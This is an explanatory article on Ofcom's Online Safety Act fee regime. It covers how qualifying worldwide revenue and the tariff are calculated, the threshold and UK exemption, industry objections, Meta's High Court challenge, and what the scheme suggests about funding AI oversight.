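# Ofcom's Online Safety Act fees as a precedent for levies on AI companies

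## Why online platforms pay for Ofcom's online safety work

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes large online platforms pay for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to oversee them. Ofcom sent the platforms their first invoices in October 2026. Whether Britain could fund AI oversight in the same way depends largely on what sort of charge the fee is and what Ofcom may spend it on, both of which Parliament settled in the Act.

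The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. It requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their UK users, especially children. It covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and user-to-user services, where people come across what other users have posted (social media, forums, video-sharing sites). It applies to services with links to the UK, wherever their owners are based. All of these services must follow the safety rules, but only those whose qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) reaches a set threshold pay the fee. QWR is broadly the money they make worldwide from the regulated parts of their services.

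### Fee, levy, tax and fine

The Ofcom charge is a cost-recovery fee. Companies pay it to Ofcom, which keeps the money, and the total may not exceed what the regulation costs. An earmarked levy is also compulsory, and the law reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose, but that purpose need not be regulation and the amount is not tied to a regulator's costs. By that definition, the Ofcom fee is an earmarked levy with a cap. A general tax has no stated purpose. The money goes into the Consolidated Fund, the government's central account, where it is available for any kind of public spending.

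Fines end up in the Consolidated Fund too. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its QWR, whichever is greater, but it hands the money to the Exchequer, so fines do not increase its budget. Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) reports that it collected £47.1 million in penalties across all its sectors in 2025/26, a total inflated by one large fine on Virgin Media. The Liberal Democrats want online safety fines ringfenced for uses such as teaching schoolchildren about online safety, and their MP Victoria Collins asked the government to do this in September 2025 (Hansard, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025*, 2025). That would make the fines similar to an earmarked levy, but only providers that break the rules would pay it.

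### The case for charging industry

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the responsible ministry, wrote in its *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* (2024) that companies raising revenue from online services should cover the costs of regulating them, which makes the regime "cost neutral to the exchequer". DSIT did not try to show that platforms cause a certain amount of harm and owe a matching sum. Its reasoning would fit almost any regulated industry, and Ofcom already charged broadcasters, telecoms companies, postal operators and video-on-demand services, as it set out in *Online Safety* (2024), the consultation that launched the new scheme. The Act extended this practice to a new and much richer set of companies. In the sectors Ofcom does not license, only companies above a revenue or turnover threshold pay.

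The idea of sparing the taxpayer had support on both sides of the House of Commons. When a Commons committee considered the regulations defining QWR on 2 September 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that the principle had won cross-party backing during the Act's passage. Nobody present disagreed. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, wanted the costs apportioned fairly, and Collins's complaints concerned fines and the Act's effectiveness. This lack of dissent is weak evidence, because the committee finished in thirteen minutes and the chair had asked members not to discuss the wider Act. Better evidence is that the reasoning survived a change of government. A Conservative Secretary of State issued the guidance in May 2024, and a Labour one, Liz Kendall, restated its reasoning in almost the same words eighteen months later.

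### What Part 6 of the Act requires

The fee rules are in Part 6 of the Act, sections 83 to 90. Under section 83, a provider (the legal entity that runs a regulated service) must notify Ofcom when it first becomes liable for the fee and whenever its liability later ends or resumes. A provider becoming liable must list all its regulated services and state its qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR), with evidence. In the scheme's first year, providers had four months from the day the threshold took effect to notify Ofcom. In later years, they must do so at least six months before the charging year begins on 1 April.

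Section 84 of the Online Safety Act creates the duty to pay. Ofcom works out each fee from the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) and any other factors it thinks appropriate. If Ofcom and the provider disagree about the revenue figure or the amount due, Ofcom decides, according to its *Legal framework*. A provider that still objects has to go to court, as Meta has done. Ofcom can take enforcement action against a provider that fails to notify or to pay in full.

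Section 88 of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to publish a statement of its charging principles before it charges any fees. Those principles must be likely to ensure that the year's total fees cover the annual cost of Ofcom's online safety functions without exceeding it. The fees must also be justifiable and proportionate, and the link between costs and fees must be transparent.

Ofcom has to set the fees from estimates, so the amount it collects will rarely match the cost of the work. After each charging year it must publish a statement of what it received, what it still expects to collect and what the work cost. Any surplus or deficit carries over into the next year's calculation. If Ofcom collects £95 million and the work costs £90 million, the next year's fees have to raise £5 million less. A shortfall raises the next year's fees in the same way, as the government minister Lord Leong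 explained to a fellow peer in *Lord Leong to Lord Stevenson Draft Online Safety Act SI*. The statement counts unpaid fees only if Ofcom is likely to recover them, so a debt it gives up on becomes part of the deficit, and the other companies cover it the following year.

Platforms' fees fund Ofcom's online safety work, but ministers still control how large the bill can get, because DSIT and the Treasury cap Ofcom's total spending. The National Audit Office audits its charges.

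### What the fee may pay for

The fee can cover only Ofcom's "online safety functions", which section 235, *“Online safety functions” and “online safety matters”*, defines broadly. They include all of Ofcom's functions under the Act, from writing codes of practice to investigating companies, and anything incidental to them. They also include a list of duties from the Communications Act 2003, so far as they relate to online services, such as promoting media literacy, assessing the impact of new rules, consulting consumers and sitting on international bodies. Answering a coroner's request for information about how someone who has died used a regulated service also counts. Under section 88, the fee can also cover the cost of preparing for any of this work.

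Section 235's list explicitly includes research about media literacy and research about users' experience of regulated services. In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom also named research into the causes of online harm, and into ways of reducing it, among the work that needs funding. The research described in Ofcom's annual report for 2025/26 includes a study that measures what children do online, randomised controlled trials of how users respond to safety features, and technical work on generative AI search and on defences against deepfakes.

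For AI, this is probably the most useful clause in the scheme, since the government's AI Security Institute mainly tests models and studies their risks. An industry fee can lawfully pay for research in Britain, and one already does. But the research has to serve Ofcom's functions, and Ofcom has to incur the cost itself. Research is also a modest part of Ofcom's spending. In 2025/26, Ofcom spent £9.1 million on audience and consumer research across every sector it regulates, not counting staff, out of operating spending of about £229 million. Nobody has yet used the fee to support an institution that mainly does research.

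### Who decides what

The Act splits the decisions between Ofcom and the Secretary of State, and gives Parliament a say over some of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| How to define QWR, and which year's revenue counts | Ofcom, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Treasury | Both Houses must approve the draft regulations |
| What evidence providers must submit | Ofcom | Either House can annul the regulations |
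| The revenue threshold | The Secretary of State, after taking Ofcom's advice | Either House can annul the regulations |
| Exemptions | Ofcom, with the Secretary of State's approval | No vote |
| The charging principles and the tariff (the percentage of QWR that companies pay) | Ofcom | No vote |

The minister has very little power over the definition of revenue, the most contentious item. Clark told the committee that the Secretary of State's role was limited to laying Ofcom's draft before Parliament. Ministers issue guidance on the charging principles, and in the 2024 version they ask for proportionality, transparency and stability. Ofcom must have regard to the guidance, which is a weaker duty than following it, and ministers cannot normally revise it more than once in three years. They have more control over who is excused from the fee, through the threshold and the exemptions. This arrangement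 partly insulates the regulator's income from politics. A company that objects to the formula has to go to Ofcom or the courts, because lobbying a minister will not change it.

### Paying for the years before the fee

Ofcom began preparing for the Online Safety Act well before it could charge anybody for the work. It used money from the licences it sells for radio frequencies under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. A 2017 change in the law lets Ofcom keep some of these receipts to fund duties it cannot yet charge for, and the rest goes to the government. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost in the meantime, because the Treasury received less licence money. A new AI regulator would have no radio frequencies to license, so it would need a grant or a loan to fund its work until it could charge fees.

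According to Ofcom, its online safety budget rose from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £47.0 million in 2023/24, £66.0 million in 2024/25 and £72.6 million in 2025/26. In the last two of those years, the spectrum money it used for online safety exceeded the budget, at £71.2 million and £87.4 million respectively. The difference probably reflects a share of Ofcom's general overheads.

Schedule 10 of the Act, *Recovery of OFCOM’s initial costs*, makes the platforms pay this back through "additional fees" on top of the annual one. The Secretary of State must fix the total in regulations, along with the formula for dividing it up. Recovery has to run over three to five consecutive charging years and cannot begin in the first. DSIT planned for it to start in 2027/28, but does not appear to have published the regulations yet. If companies still owe money when the period ends, Ofcom works out what remains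 with a simple formula:

recoverable amount = C − (F − R) − D

Here C is the total initial costs, F is the additional fees received so far, R is any refunds, and D is any amount the Secretary of State has agreed to write off. Each year, Ofcom charges for the part of the remaining balance that it does not expect to collect from existing debts, until nothing is left or the Secretary of State ends the process.

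About £247 million is at stake, counting the first two years' budgets and the spectrum money used in the next two. This rough estimate leaves out anything Ofcom spent before April 2022, and the official figure may differ. Spread evenly, it would add about £49 million a year to the bill over five years, or £82 million a year over three. The three-year option would nearly double the annual bill, since online safety work cost Ofcom £88.8 million in 2025/26.

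Only companies that owe the annual fee in a given year pay the additional fee for that year. A platform that first crosses the threshold in 2028 could therefore help pay for preparations made in 2023, while one that has shrunk below it by the time the additional fees are charged does not. Ofcom passes the additional fees to the Consolidated Fund to replace the lost spectrum receipts. The scheme will not be cost neutral to the exchequer until the fees have fully replaced those receipts.

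### From consultation to first invoice

Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2024) web page, which it has kept updating, and Ofcom's *Statement of Charging Principles* (2025) supply most of the dates:

- **24 October 2024 to 9 January 2025:** Ofcom consults on how to define QWR, where to put the threshold and whom to exempt.
- **26 June 2025:** Ofcom publishes its decisions, and the Secretary of State lays its draft regulations before Parliament.
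- **18 July to 1 October 2025:** Ofcom runs two consultations on guidance, one about calculating QWR and one about notifying.
- **18 November 2025:** Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, accepts Ofcom's advice on the threshold, approves the exemption it proposed and says she will review the threshold after the first year.
- **11 December 2025:** The threshold regulations take effect, and providers have until 11 April 2026 to notify.
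- **17 March 2026:** Ofcom publishes its charging principles, the last document it needed before it could charge.

The first charging year began two weeks later, on 1 April 2026. Ofcom had expected to send the invoices in September (*Online safety fees*, 2025) but sent them in October, three years after the Act became law.

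## How the fee is calculated and collected

Each provider works out its own revenue from the regulated parts of its services, and Ofcom uses that figure to calculate the provider's share of the year's costs. The main difficulty is deciding which revenue counts. For example, a hypothetical music streaming company might have worldwide revenue of £4 billion, with £3.5 billion from subscriptions and £500 million from advertising. Its subscribers can also share playlists and chat with friends. Ofcom's 2024 consultation included a similar case study, without the numbers.

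### Which revenue counts

The provider first lists its regulated services and the relevant parts of each, meaning the parts where users may come across regulated user-generated content, search results or pornography. The music company would list its chat feature but not its music player.

A provider with several regulated services adds their revenue together. If a social network brings in £200 million and a file-sharing site £150 million, the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) is £350 million. Revenue from a service with no links to the UK doesn't count. A company that operates in many countries therefore has to decide whether it runs one service or several, and the answer can greatly change its QWR. The guidance says only that providers should consider this carefully in each case.

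Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on its revenue guidance defines qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) as all revenue that arises anywhere in the world in connection with the relevant parts of a regulated service. Ofcom had originally proposed counting every part. Most of the revenue comes from advertising, subscriptions and one-off payments, but commissions and donations count too. Companies report revenue as they normally would in their accounts and may not deduct expenses, so a company that makes a loss still pays. Advertising revenue also counts if a sister company bills the advertisers.

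Ofcom based the fee on worldwide revenue partly because many companies do not account for their UK revenue separately. The choice also made little difference to who would pay most, because the five largest providers in Ofcom's sample had around 90% of the total whether Ofcom counted worldwide or UK revenue. Meta is contesting the use of worldwide revenue in court.

### Splitting mixed revenue

When revenue comes only partly from the relevant parts, the regulations require companies to split it on a "just and reasonable" basis but do not give a formula. Ofcom's guidance suggests asking whether the company would have earned the money without the relevant parts. If it would have earned less, some of the revenue counts, even if it came from an unregulated service. For example, if the music company also sold concert tickets on a separate website, and subscribers bought some of them because friends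 had recommended the concerts in the chat, part of the ticket revenue might count.

The music company can split its advertising revenue easily, because it knows where each advert appeared. Adverts in the chat brought in £60 million. Subscriptions are harder, since a single monthly payment buys both the music and the chat. Ofcom's case study considers three ways to split them, and they give very different results:

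| Basis for splitting subscriptions | Chat's share (invented) | Subscription revenue counted | QWR, including £60 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users' time spent in the chat | 6% | £210 million | £270 million |
| Share of advertising revenue earned in the chat | 12% | £420 million | £480 million |
| Share of operating costs spent on the chat | 4% | £140 million | £200 million |

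Ofcom thought that a company could reasonably use the time or advertising method. It doubted the cost method, because the cost of running a chat feature may not reflect how much the feature contributes to subscriptions. The music company could therefore defend a QWR of £270 million or £480 million. Only the cost method would take it below the £250 million threshold.

The final guidance also sets out principles for the calculation. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* (2025) lists them as completeness, accuracy, causality, objectivity, consistency and transparency. These principles should stop a company from switching methods every year to get the lowest figure, but they do not obviously settle whether time or advertising is the better measure.

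### The threshold and the UK exemption

A provider owes the fee if its QWR is at least £250 million, unless its UK referable revenue (the part of QWR that comes from UK users) is under £10 million. If the music company splits its subscriptions by time and earns 8% of its QWR from UK users, its UK referable revenue is £21.6 million, so it has to pay.

The exemption exists because a large foreign company with few British customers might otherwise leave the UK or never enter it. A company at the threshold qualifies if less than 4% of its QWR comes from the UK. A company with £50 billion of QWR would need a UK share below 0.02%, so the exemption is of little use to the largest platforms. Only companies that want to claim the exemption need to work out their UK revenue, and Ofcom admits that this could be difficult.

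The fee jumps sharply for some companies when their UK revenue reaches £10 million. A company with £5 billion of QWR pays nothing if it earns £9.9 million from UK users, but at £10 million it owes a fee on the full £5 billion. At Ofcom's early estimate of the tariff (0.02% to 0.03%), that fee would be £1 million to £1.5 million, or 10% to 15% of its UK revenue. Few companies are likely to be in this position, but those that are have a good reason to stay small in Britain, which the exemption is meant to prevent.

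### How Ofcom arrived at £250 million

More than 100,000 services may fall under the Act, and Ofcom did not want to bill most of them. It asked 30 companies for revenue data, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime fees and penalties consultation*. Ofcom's chart of the results covers 27 providers, using financial years that ended in 2023:

| Estimated QWR | Providers |
|---|---|
| Under £50 million | 3 |
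| £50 million to £200 million | 3 |
| £200 million to £500 million | 4 |
| £500 million to £1 billion | 1 |
| £1 billion to £10 billion | 11 |
| Over £10 billion | 5 |

Together these providers had between £350 billion and £400 billion of QWR.

Ofcom wanted to spare small and medium-sized businesses, which official definitions generally cap at £25 million to £50 million of revenue. It rejected a £50 million threshold because many fairly small companies would have had to pay without noticeably reducing anyone else's bill. A hundred extra providers with revenue of £50 million each would add only £5 billion, or 1% to 2%, to the total revenue. Ofcom also feared that the number of payers could rise sharply if the threshold were below £200 million. It considered anything from £200 million to £500 million acceptable and picked a figure near the bottom of that range to spread the cost a little more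 widely.

The choice of threshold within that range made little difference to the sample. Before any exemptions, 21 of the 27 providers would have met a £200 million threshold and 17 a £500 million one. Ofcom expected about 20 providers from the sample to pay, and perhaps 40 in all. It had mostly questioned large companies, so its data were good for identifying who would pay the most but poor for estimating how many companies have revenue just above £250 million.

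### Notifying Ofcom

A company that becomes liable submits its notification through an online portal. The notification must include all its regulated services, even those that earn nothing, and a senior manager must declare that the evidence is accurate and complete.

Ofcom generally expects a company to provide a spreadsheet showing its calculation and a commentary explaining it. The commentary should cover how the company treated each type of revenue, why it chose its method of splitting mixed revenue rather than another, and why its QWR differs from the revenue in its financial statements. The company should normally convert foreign currency amounts at the average exchange rate for the year, since a single day's rate could distort the result.

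After the first year, a company that is still liable does not notify again. Ofcom sends it a request for updated figures instead.

### From the tariff to the invoice

Once Ofcom has checked the notifications, it needs two formulas:

tariff = costs to be recovered ÷ total QWR of all fee-payers

fee = tariff × the provider's QWR

Ofcom cannot set the tariff until all the companies have reported, because everyone's revenue goes into the total. In 2024 Ofcom illustrated the method with costs of £70 million and total QWR of £350 billion to £400 billion, which gave a tariff of just under 0.02%. It later told companies to plan for 0.02% to 0.03%, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* reported. At those rates, the fees would be:

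| QWR | Fee at 0.02% | Fee at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| £249 million | £0 | £0 |
| £250 million | £50,000 | £75,000 |
| £270 million (the music company, splitting by time) | £54,000 | £81,000 |
| £480 million (the music company, splitting by advertising) | £96,000 | £144,000 |
| £50 billion | £10 million | £15 million |

These are estimates, not the invoiced amounts. Ofcom has since published the actual 2026/27 tariff in its updated tariff tables. As a rough check on the planning range, dividing Ofcom's 2025/26 costs of £88.8 million by the 2024 estimate of total QWR would give a tariff of 0.022% to 0.025%.

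Ofcom considered several other ways of dividing its costs among companies. With a flat fee, 20 companies would each have paid £3.5 million towards costs of £70 million. The smallest would have paid around 1% of its QWR, and the five largest would together have covered a quarter of the costs instead of 91%. Ofcom also considered charging more to companies that take up more of its time or run riskier services. It decided that its workload would vary too much from year to year, and that companies facing higher fees for higher risk might play down the risks in their own assessments.

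Another option was to charge only for revenue above £250 million. A provider with £300 million of QWR would then pay on £50 million of it, and the fee would no longer jump at the threshold. Ofcom thought the jump too small to justify the extra administration and the higher bills for larger companies. A £50,000 fee is small for a company with £250 million of revenue, and preparing the evidence may cost more than the fee.

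### The first year

More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for 2026/27, slightly more than the upper end of its estimate. In October 2026, Ofcom invoiced all those that had declared themselves liable. They had 30 days to pay, although companies with larger invoices could pay in instalments over the rest of the financial year.

If the five largest companies still account for about 90% of the total, and the bill is close to last year's £88.8 million, they would pay an average of £16 million. The remaining 35 or more would share about £9 million, an average of roughly £250,000. The 90% figure comes from Ofcom's sample of mostly large companies, so the real split may differ.

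Ofcom also published an alphabetical list of the legal entities it had invoiced. It had confirmed plans for the list in March, along with updated rules on overpayments and underpayments, according to MLex's *UK finalizes online safety fees regime, confirms public list of paying platforms* (2026). Outsiders can use the list to spot a large platform that is missing, but they cannot tell whether it failed to notify Ofcom or was exempt.

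Some notifications left out recommended evidence or did not explain why the company had departed from the guidance. Ofcom had to send formal information requests to some providers. In October it published a reminder that companies should describe the relevant parts of each service, show how much revenue came from those parts and how much from the rest, and justify leaving out any significant source of revenue. Ofcom has not said how many companies fell short, or whether it changed anyone's QWR as a result.

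### Last year's revenue, or the year before's

Ofcom bases the 2026/27 fee on revenue from the 2024 calendar year and will base the 2027/28 fee on revenue from 2025. It chose this gap of two calendar years so that companies could rely on finished annual accounts, and it uses the same gap for broadcasting and telecoms.

The Act's notification deadline would make a shorter gap difficult anyway. For the charging year that begins in April 2027, companies had to report by 30 September 2026, when the latest complete calendar year was 2025.

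For a fast-growing company, the gap works as a discount. Suppose a provider's QWR is £200 million in 2024 and triples every year. It pays nothing for 2026/27, although its QWR in 2026 is £1.8 billion. For 2027/28 it pays on its 2025 figure of £600 million, while it earns £5.4 billion in 2027. At a tariff of 0.025%, the fee is £150,000, or less than 0.003% of its current QWR. In general, once a company is above the threshold, if its QWR multiplies by *g* each year:

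fee as a share of current QWR = tariff ÷ *g*²

Because the fee is based on revenue from two years earlier, a company whose revenue triples every year pays a ninth of the tariff rate on its current revenue, while one whose revenue halves every year pays four times the rate. Ofcom has to recover the same total, so slower-growing companies make up the difference. The discount lasts only as long as the rapid growth, but a young company could cause Ofcom a lot of work in the two years before its fee reflects its growth.

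### Self-reported figures

Ofcom depends on companies to report their own revenue. Large listed companies publish their total revenue, which makes it hard to hide a business altogether, but they have much more room for judgement in deciding how much of it comes from the relevant parts of a regulated service. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that this split can have a significant effect on qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR).

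If one company underreports its qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR), the others pay more. Suppose Ofcom's costs are £90 million and total QWR is £400 billion, so a company with £100 billion should pay £22.5 million. If it reports only £80 billion, the tariff rises, but its own fee falls to about £18.9 million and everyone else pays about 5% more. Ofcom still collects £90 million, so it loses no money by missing the error, and the companies that overpay would probably never see the calculation.

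The maximum fine uses the same definition of revenue as the fee, which gives companies a stronger reason to keep QWR low. For the company in this example, a method that removes £20 billion from QWR saves £3.6 million in fees and could lower the maximum fine by £2 billion. The effect on fines also gives Ofcom a reason to check the figures carefully, even though its fee income does not depend on them. Ofcom's group director for online safety, Oliver Griffiths, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the fee process had given Ofcom QWR figures for "all these big companies", which it could now use when setting penalties. Griffiths later wrote to the committee about this evidence in *Online Safety Act* (2026).

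### Collecting the money

The same letter, dated 6 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to make overseas companies pay. Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, about 2% of the total. When a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise it has to find people and assets abroad, and a foreign court may not recognise the British judgment. Griffiths added that some providers had deliberately structured themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating in places where companies have to make little information public.

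Ofcom should find fees easier to collect than fines. Most of the fined companies were small and based overseas, whereas every fee-payer has at least £250 million of QWR and £10 million of UK revenue. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay and to have UK assets. But a website can earn £10 million from users in Britain without owning anything there. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service or cut off its UK income only because the service has not paid a fine. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider changing this.

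If a provider refused to pay its fee, Ofcom would add the debt to the other providers' bill in a later year. A smaller provider's debt would raise their fees only slightly, but a refusal by one of the five largest could leave a gap of £16 million or more. The largest companies are also the most likely to have British offices and bank accounts, however, which would make their debts easier to collect.

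## Industry objections and Meta's court challenge

Ofcom's 2024 consultation on the fee drew 26 responses, according to TIGA's *Ofcom Update* (2025), an Ofcom notice that the games trade body shared. When Ofcom published the responses alongside its final decisions, Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Meta, Google and others push back on proposed UK online safety fees* that Meta, Google, Microsoft and X were among the critics.

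Google supported charging fees to cover Ofcom's costs, and Meta thought an annual fee would encourage companies to comply with the Act. They disagreed with Ofcom mostly about how to divide the fixed total among the companies paying it.

### Worldwide or UK revenue

Google objected in detail to basing fees on worldwide revenue. It called it irrational to charge companies on money they earn from users outside the UK, because the Act exists to make services safer for people in the UK and its duties concern how a service operates there. Hammy Media, which runs the pornography site xHamster, also opposed the worldwide base in its *Response to Ofcom’s Consultation on Online Safety Fees and Penalties* (2024).

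Google compared two companies. The first has £800 million of worldwide revenue, including £11 million from the UK, and has to pay. The second earns £240 million, all in the UK, and pays nothing. At Ofcom's early estimate of the tariff, the first company would owe only £160,000 to £240,000, or about 1.5% to 2.2% of its UK revenue. The second is exempt because its revenue is below the £250 million threshold, and it would still be exempt if Ofcom counted only UK revenue.

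Google also complained that companies would pay twice for the same users, because the EU charges its own fee based on European users. This is not quite right, since each regulator recovers only its own costs. Counting European revenue changes how companies split Ofcom's costs, but it does not make them pay twice for European regulation.

Google had a stronger argument about record-keeping. Ofcom had said that many companies lack separate UK figures, but those that want the £10 million exemption have to estimate them anyway, so they can do the same for the fee.

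Ofcom kept the worldwide base in its June 2025 decisions, relying on the exemption to limit the risk that large foreign companies would avoid Britain.

### Where to put the threshold

Meta wanted more companies to pay. In a joint response with its subsidiary WhatsApp, it proposed a revenue threshold of £65 million to £100 million. The lower figure adds 30%, to allow for future increases, to £50 million, the top of the usual range for medium-sized businesses. A company with revenue of £65 million would owe £13,000 at a tariff of 0.02%. Meta suggested that if this seemed too much, Ofcom could charge smaller companies a lower percentage, as it already does for some television and radio licences.

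Ofcom had pointed out that extra payers of that size would barely reduce the largest companies' fees, so this does not look like an attempt to shift the bill onto smaller companies. Meta said that saving money was not its aim. A company that pays every year is reminded each time that the Act applies to it, and Ofcom gets fresh information about the company.

Meta also proposed charging any company with a service that reached 3 million monthly UK users (about 5% of the population), even if its revenue was below the threshold. The £10 million exemption would still apply. Ofcom had chosen its sample of companies for their likely UK reach, and six of the 27 had revenue under £200 million.

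Ofcom worried that the number of fee payers could jump if the threshold fell below £200 million. Meta replied that a sample of 27 mostly large companies could not show this, and that Ofcom already collected annual fees on about 1,500 shared radio licences. Meta's criticism of the evidence was fair. Ofcom still kept the threshold at £250 million, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

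### Splitting the revenue

The companies had more success in limiting which revenue counts. Google asked Ofcom to count only revenue from the user-to-user part of a service, and to exclude revenue the company would have earned anyway. Ofcom narrowed its definition of revenue to the relevant parts of a service, and its guidance includes a test similar to Google's second proposal.

X's legal entity, Twitter International, went further and asked Ofcom to let companies ignore minor features that bring in very little revenue. Ofcom still tells companies in its guidance to include all revenue that arises in connection with the relevant parts of their services.

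Ukie, the UK games industry's trade body, feared that games companies would pay more than companies that cause Ofcom more work, and would have little guidance on how to split their revenue. Games companies can have larger worldwide revenues than many social platforms, but they rarely make money directly from the features that let players talk to each other. Ukie preferred a fee based on the number of UK users. The narrower definition should help, since the price of a game does not count just because players can chat, but how much of a game's revenue depends on the chat is still a matter of judgement.

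Google wanted a clearer definition but agreed with Ofcom that companies should choose how to split their revenue. A clearer definition is hard to combine with that freedom because reasonable methods can give quite different figures.

Google also objected to basing fees on the combined revenue of all a provider's services. In its example, a company with one service earning £251 million and another earning £20 million pays on £271 million. If separate companies ran the two services, the smaller one would pay nothing. Google warned that this could encourage companies to split themselves up, but Ofcom kept the rule. At a tariff of 0.02%, the split in Google's example would save £4,000 a year, which would hardly cover the legal costs.

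### Does a flat percentage match the work?

Meta correctly argued that the fees would not reflect how much each company costs Ofcom, but the Act requires only the total to match Ofcom's costs. The fees must also be proportionate. Google supported the flat percentage, saying it was consistent and matched what each company could afford. It also wanted discounts for services that reduce their risks, which is similar to the risk-based fees Ofcom had already rejected.

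X wanted fees based on profit instead of revenue. This would protect companies that are losing money, but an unprofitable platform can create as much work for a regulator as a profitable one, and profitable companies would have to cover its share.

Meta's main proposal was a cap, so that no company would pay more than 20% of total fees. If one company had £115 billion of a £475 billion revenue total, Ofcom would ignore £25 billion of its revenue, leaving it with £90 billion out of £450 billion. Meta said this would prevent large swings in fees when one company grew quickly, and would avoid the impression that a company paying much of Ofcom's budget might get special treatment. A regulator that depends on a few payers can look compromised even if it is not. Ofcom's formula has no such cap.

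### Who controls Ofcom's spending?

Google wanted Ofcom to publish a detailed breakdown of its planned costs each year and let companies challenge it. Google pointed out that the energy regulator, Ofgem, publishes its planned spending in advance. It also asked for refunds or credits when Ofcom collects too much, and for each fee to be capped at a percentage of the company's income.

Meta was less concerned about Ofcom's costs. It noted that they had risen every year but accepted that the Treasury's spending cap and the National Audit Office's checks were valuable safeguards. It asked Ofcom to listen to suggestions for saving money and consider naming a contact for questions about costs.

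Google got part of what it wanted. Ofcom publishes its budgeted costs with the tariff and carries any surplus into the next year's calculation, as the Act requires. But the companies cannot veto the budget. Google had reason to worry, since the cost in 2025/26 was about 27% above the figure Ofcom had used to illustrate the fee, although some of that gap may reflect general overheads.

### Meta goes to court

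Meta applied for judicial review in spring 2026. In a judicial review, the court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose the best policy. At a preliminary hearing on 7 May, Ofcom's lawyer, Javan Herberg, said Ofcom might have to refund fees if Meta won, as Tobin reported for Reuters. Ofcom would still have to recover its costs, so the money would presumably come from companies whose share rose under the new method.

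The trade body CCIA and Fortnite maker Epic Games intervened on Meta's side. The children's rights group 5Rights intervened on Ofcom's side, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *Meta’s UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted*. TikTok, X, Snap and Pinterest had not publicly joined the case by May.

The High Court heard the case on 13 and 14 October. Meta argued that Ofcom had read its powers too broadly when it defined qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR). On the first day, Meta said Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. It also argued that the result was disproportionate. Its lawyer, Monica Carss-Frisk, said companies such as Meta could bear "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs", although the Act covers many services. Meta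 also challenged how Ofcom calculates maximum fines when companies in the same group are jointly liable.

Meta took a tougher line in court than it had in the consultation, when it asked for a lower threshold and a cap but was content for Ofcom to calculate each fee from worldwide revenue. Its argument in court was much closer to Google's.

Ofcom said it had "struck a careful balance", and its lawyer called Meta's challenge to its expertise "outlandish" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). Ofcom also stressed that the rules set the maximum fine, not the amount it would impose. This is a reasonable defence of the fines but not of the fees, because Ofcom charges every company the full percentage.

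5Rights argued that Parliament had always intended the Act to have a global reach, because the industry is global. The 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights to give evidence in landmark Meta case in the UK* focuses on fines and the need to deter companies from harming children. Ministers had made a similar point about deterrence when the regulations went through Parliament. In September 2025, one told peers that the definition of QWR would help make the penalties regime a suitable deterrent (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both Houses approved the regulations, but a court can still strike them down if they go beyond the powers in the Act.

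Stanciuc reported that Alexandros Antoniou, a senior lecturer in media law, thought Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. The Act's wording seems to support this view. Parliament left Ofcom to define "qualifying worldwide revenue", and it would be strange if the only lawful definition of that phrase were UK revenue. But the word "qualifying" allows Ofcom to exclude some revenue, so Meta could still argue that Ofcom should have excluded more.

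### Fees and fines

The Act uses the same definition of qualifying worldwide revenue (QWR) for fees and the ordinary maximum fine, so the court cannot easily change one without changing the other. But a change to the revenue base would affect the two calculations very differently.

Suppose that Ofcom's costs are £90 million, all fee-payers together have £400 billion of worldwide revenue, and one company has £100 billion of it. If every company earns 6% of its revenue in the UK, switching to UK revenue has these effects on the large company:

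| | Worldwide revenue | UK revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted | £100 billion | £6 billion |
| Tariff | 0.0225% | 0.375% |
| Annual fee | £22.5 million | £22.5 million |
| Maximum fine (10%) | £10 billion | £600 million |

The fee stays the same because every company's revenue shrinks by the same proportion and the tariff rises to compensate. If the large company earned only 4% of its revenue in the UK while the others still earned 6%, its annual fee would fall by about £6 million, to about £16.4 million. Its maximum fine would fall by £9.6 billion, to £400 million.

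This weakens Meta's complaint about bearing most of the cost. Basing fees on UK revenue might change how the five largest companies split their roughly 90% share of the bill, but they would still pay most of it. Meta's proposed 20% cap would have done more to spread the cost.

Meta's fee is probably in the tens of millions of pounds. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* used worldwide revenue of about $165 billion (roughly £130 billion), Meta's figure for 2024, the year that determines the first fee. If nearly all of that revenue counts, the fee would be £26 million to £39 million at Ofcom's early estimate of the tariff, and the maximum fine would be about £13 billion. Both figures are likely to rise, since Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025. Because the maximum fine is hundreds of times the fee, it would be surprising if Meta had gone to court mainly over the fee.

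### Joint liability

When Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable for a breach, the maximum fine depends on the whole group's worldwide revenue, including revenue from businesses that the Act does not regulate. For example, a group might earn £1 billion from a regulated social network and £49 billion from selling computers. The maximum fine would be £100 million if only the company that runs the network were liable, but £5 billion if its parent were jointly liable.

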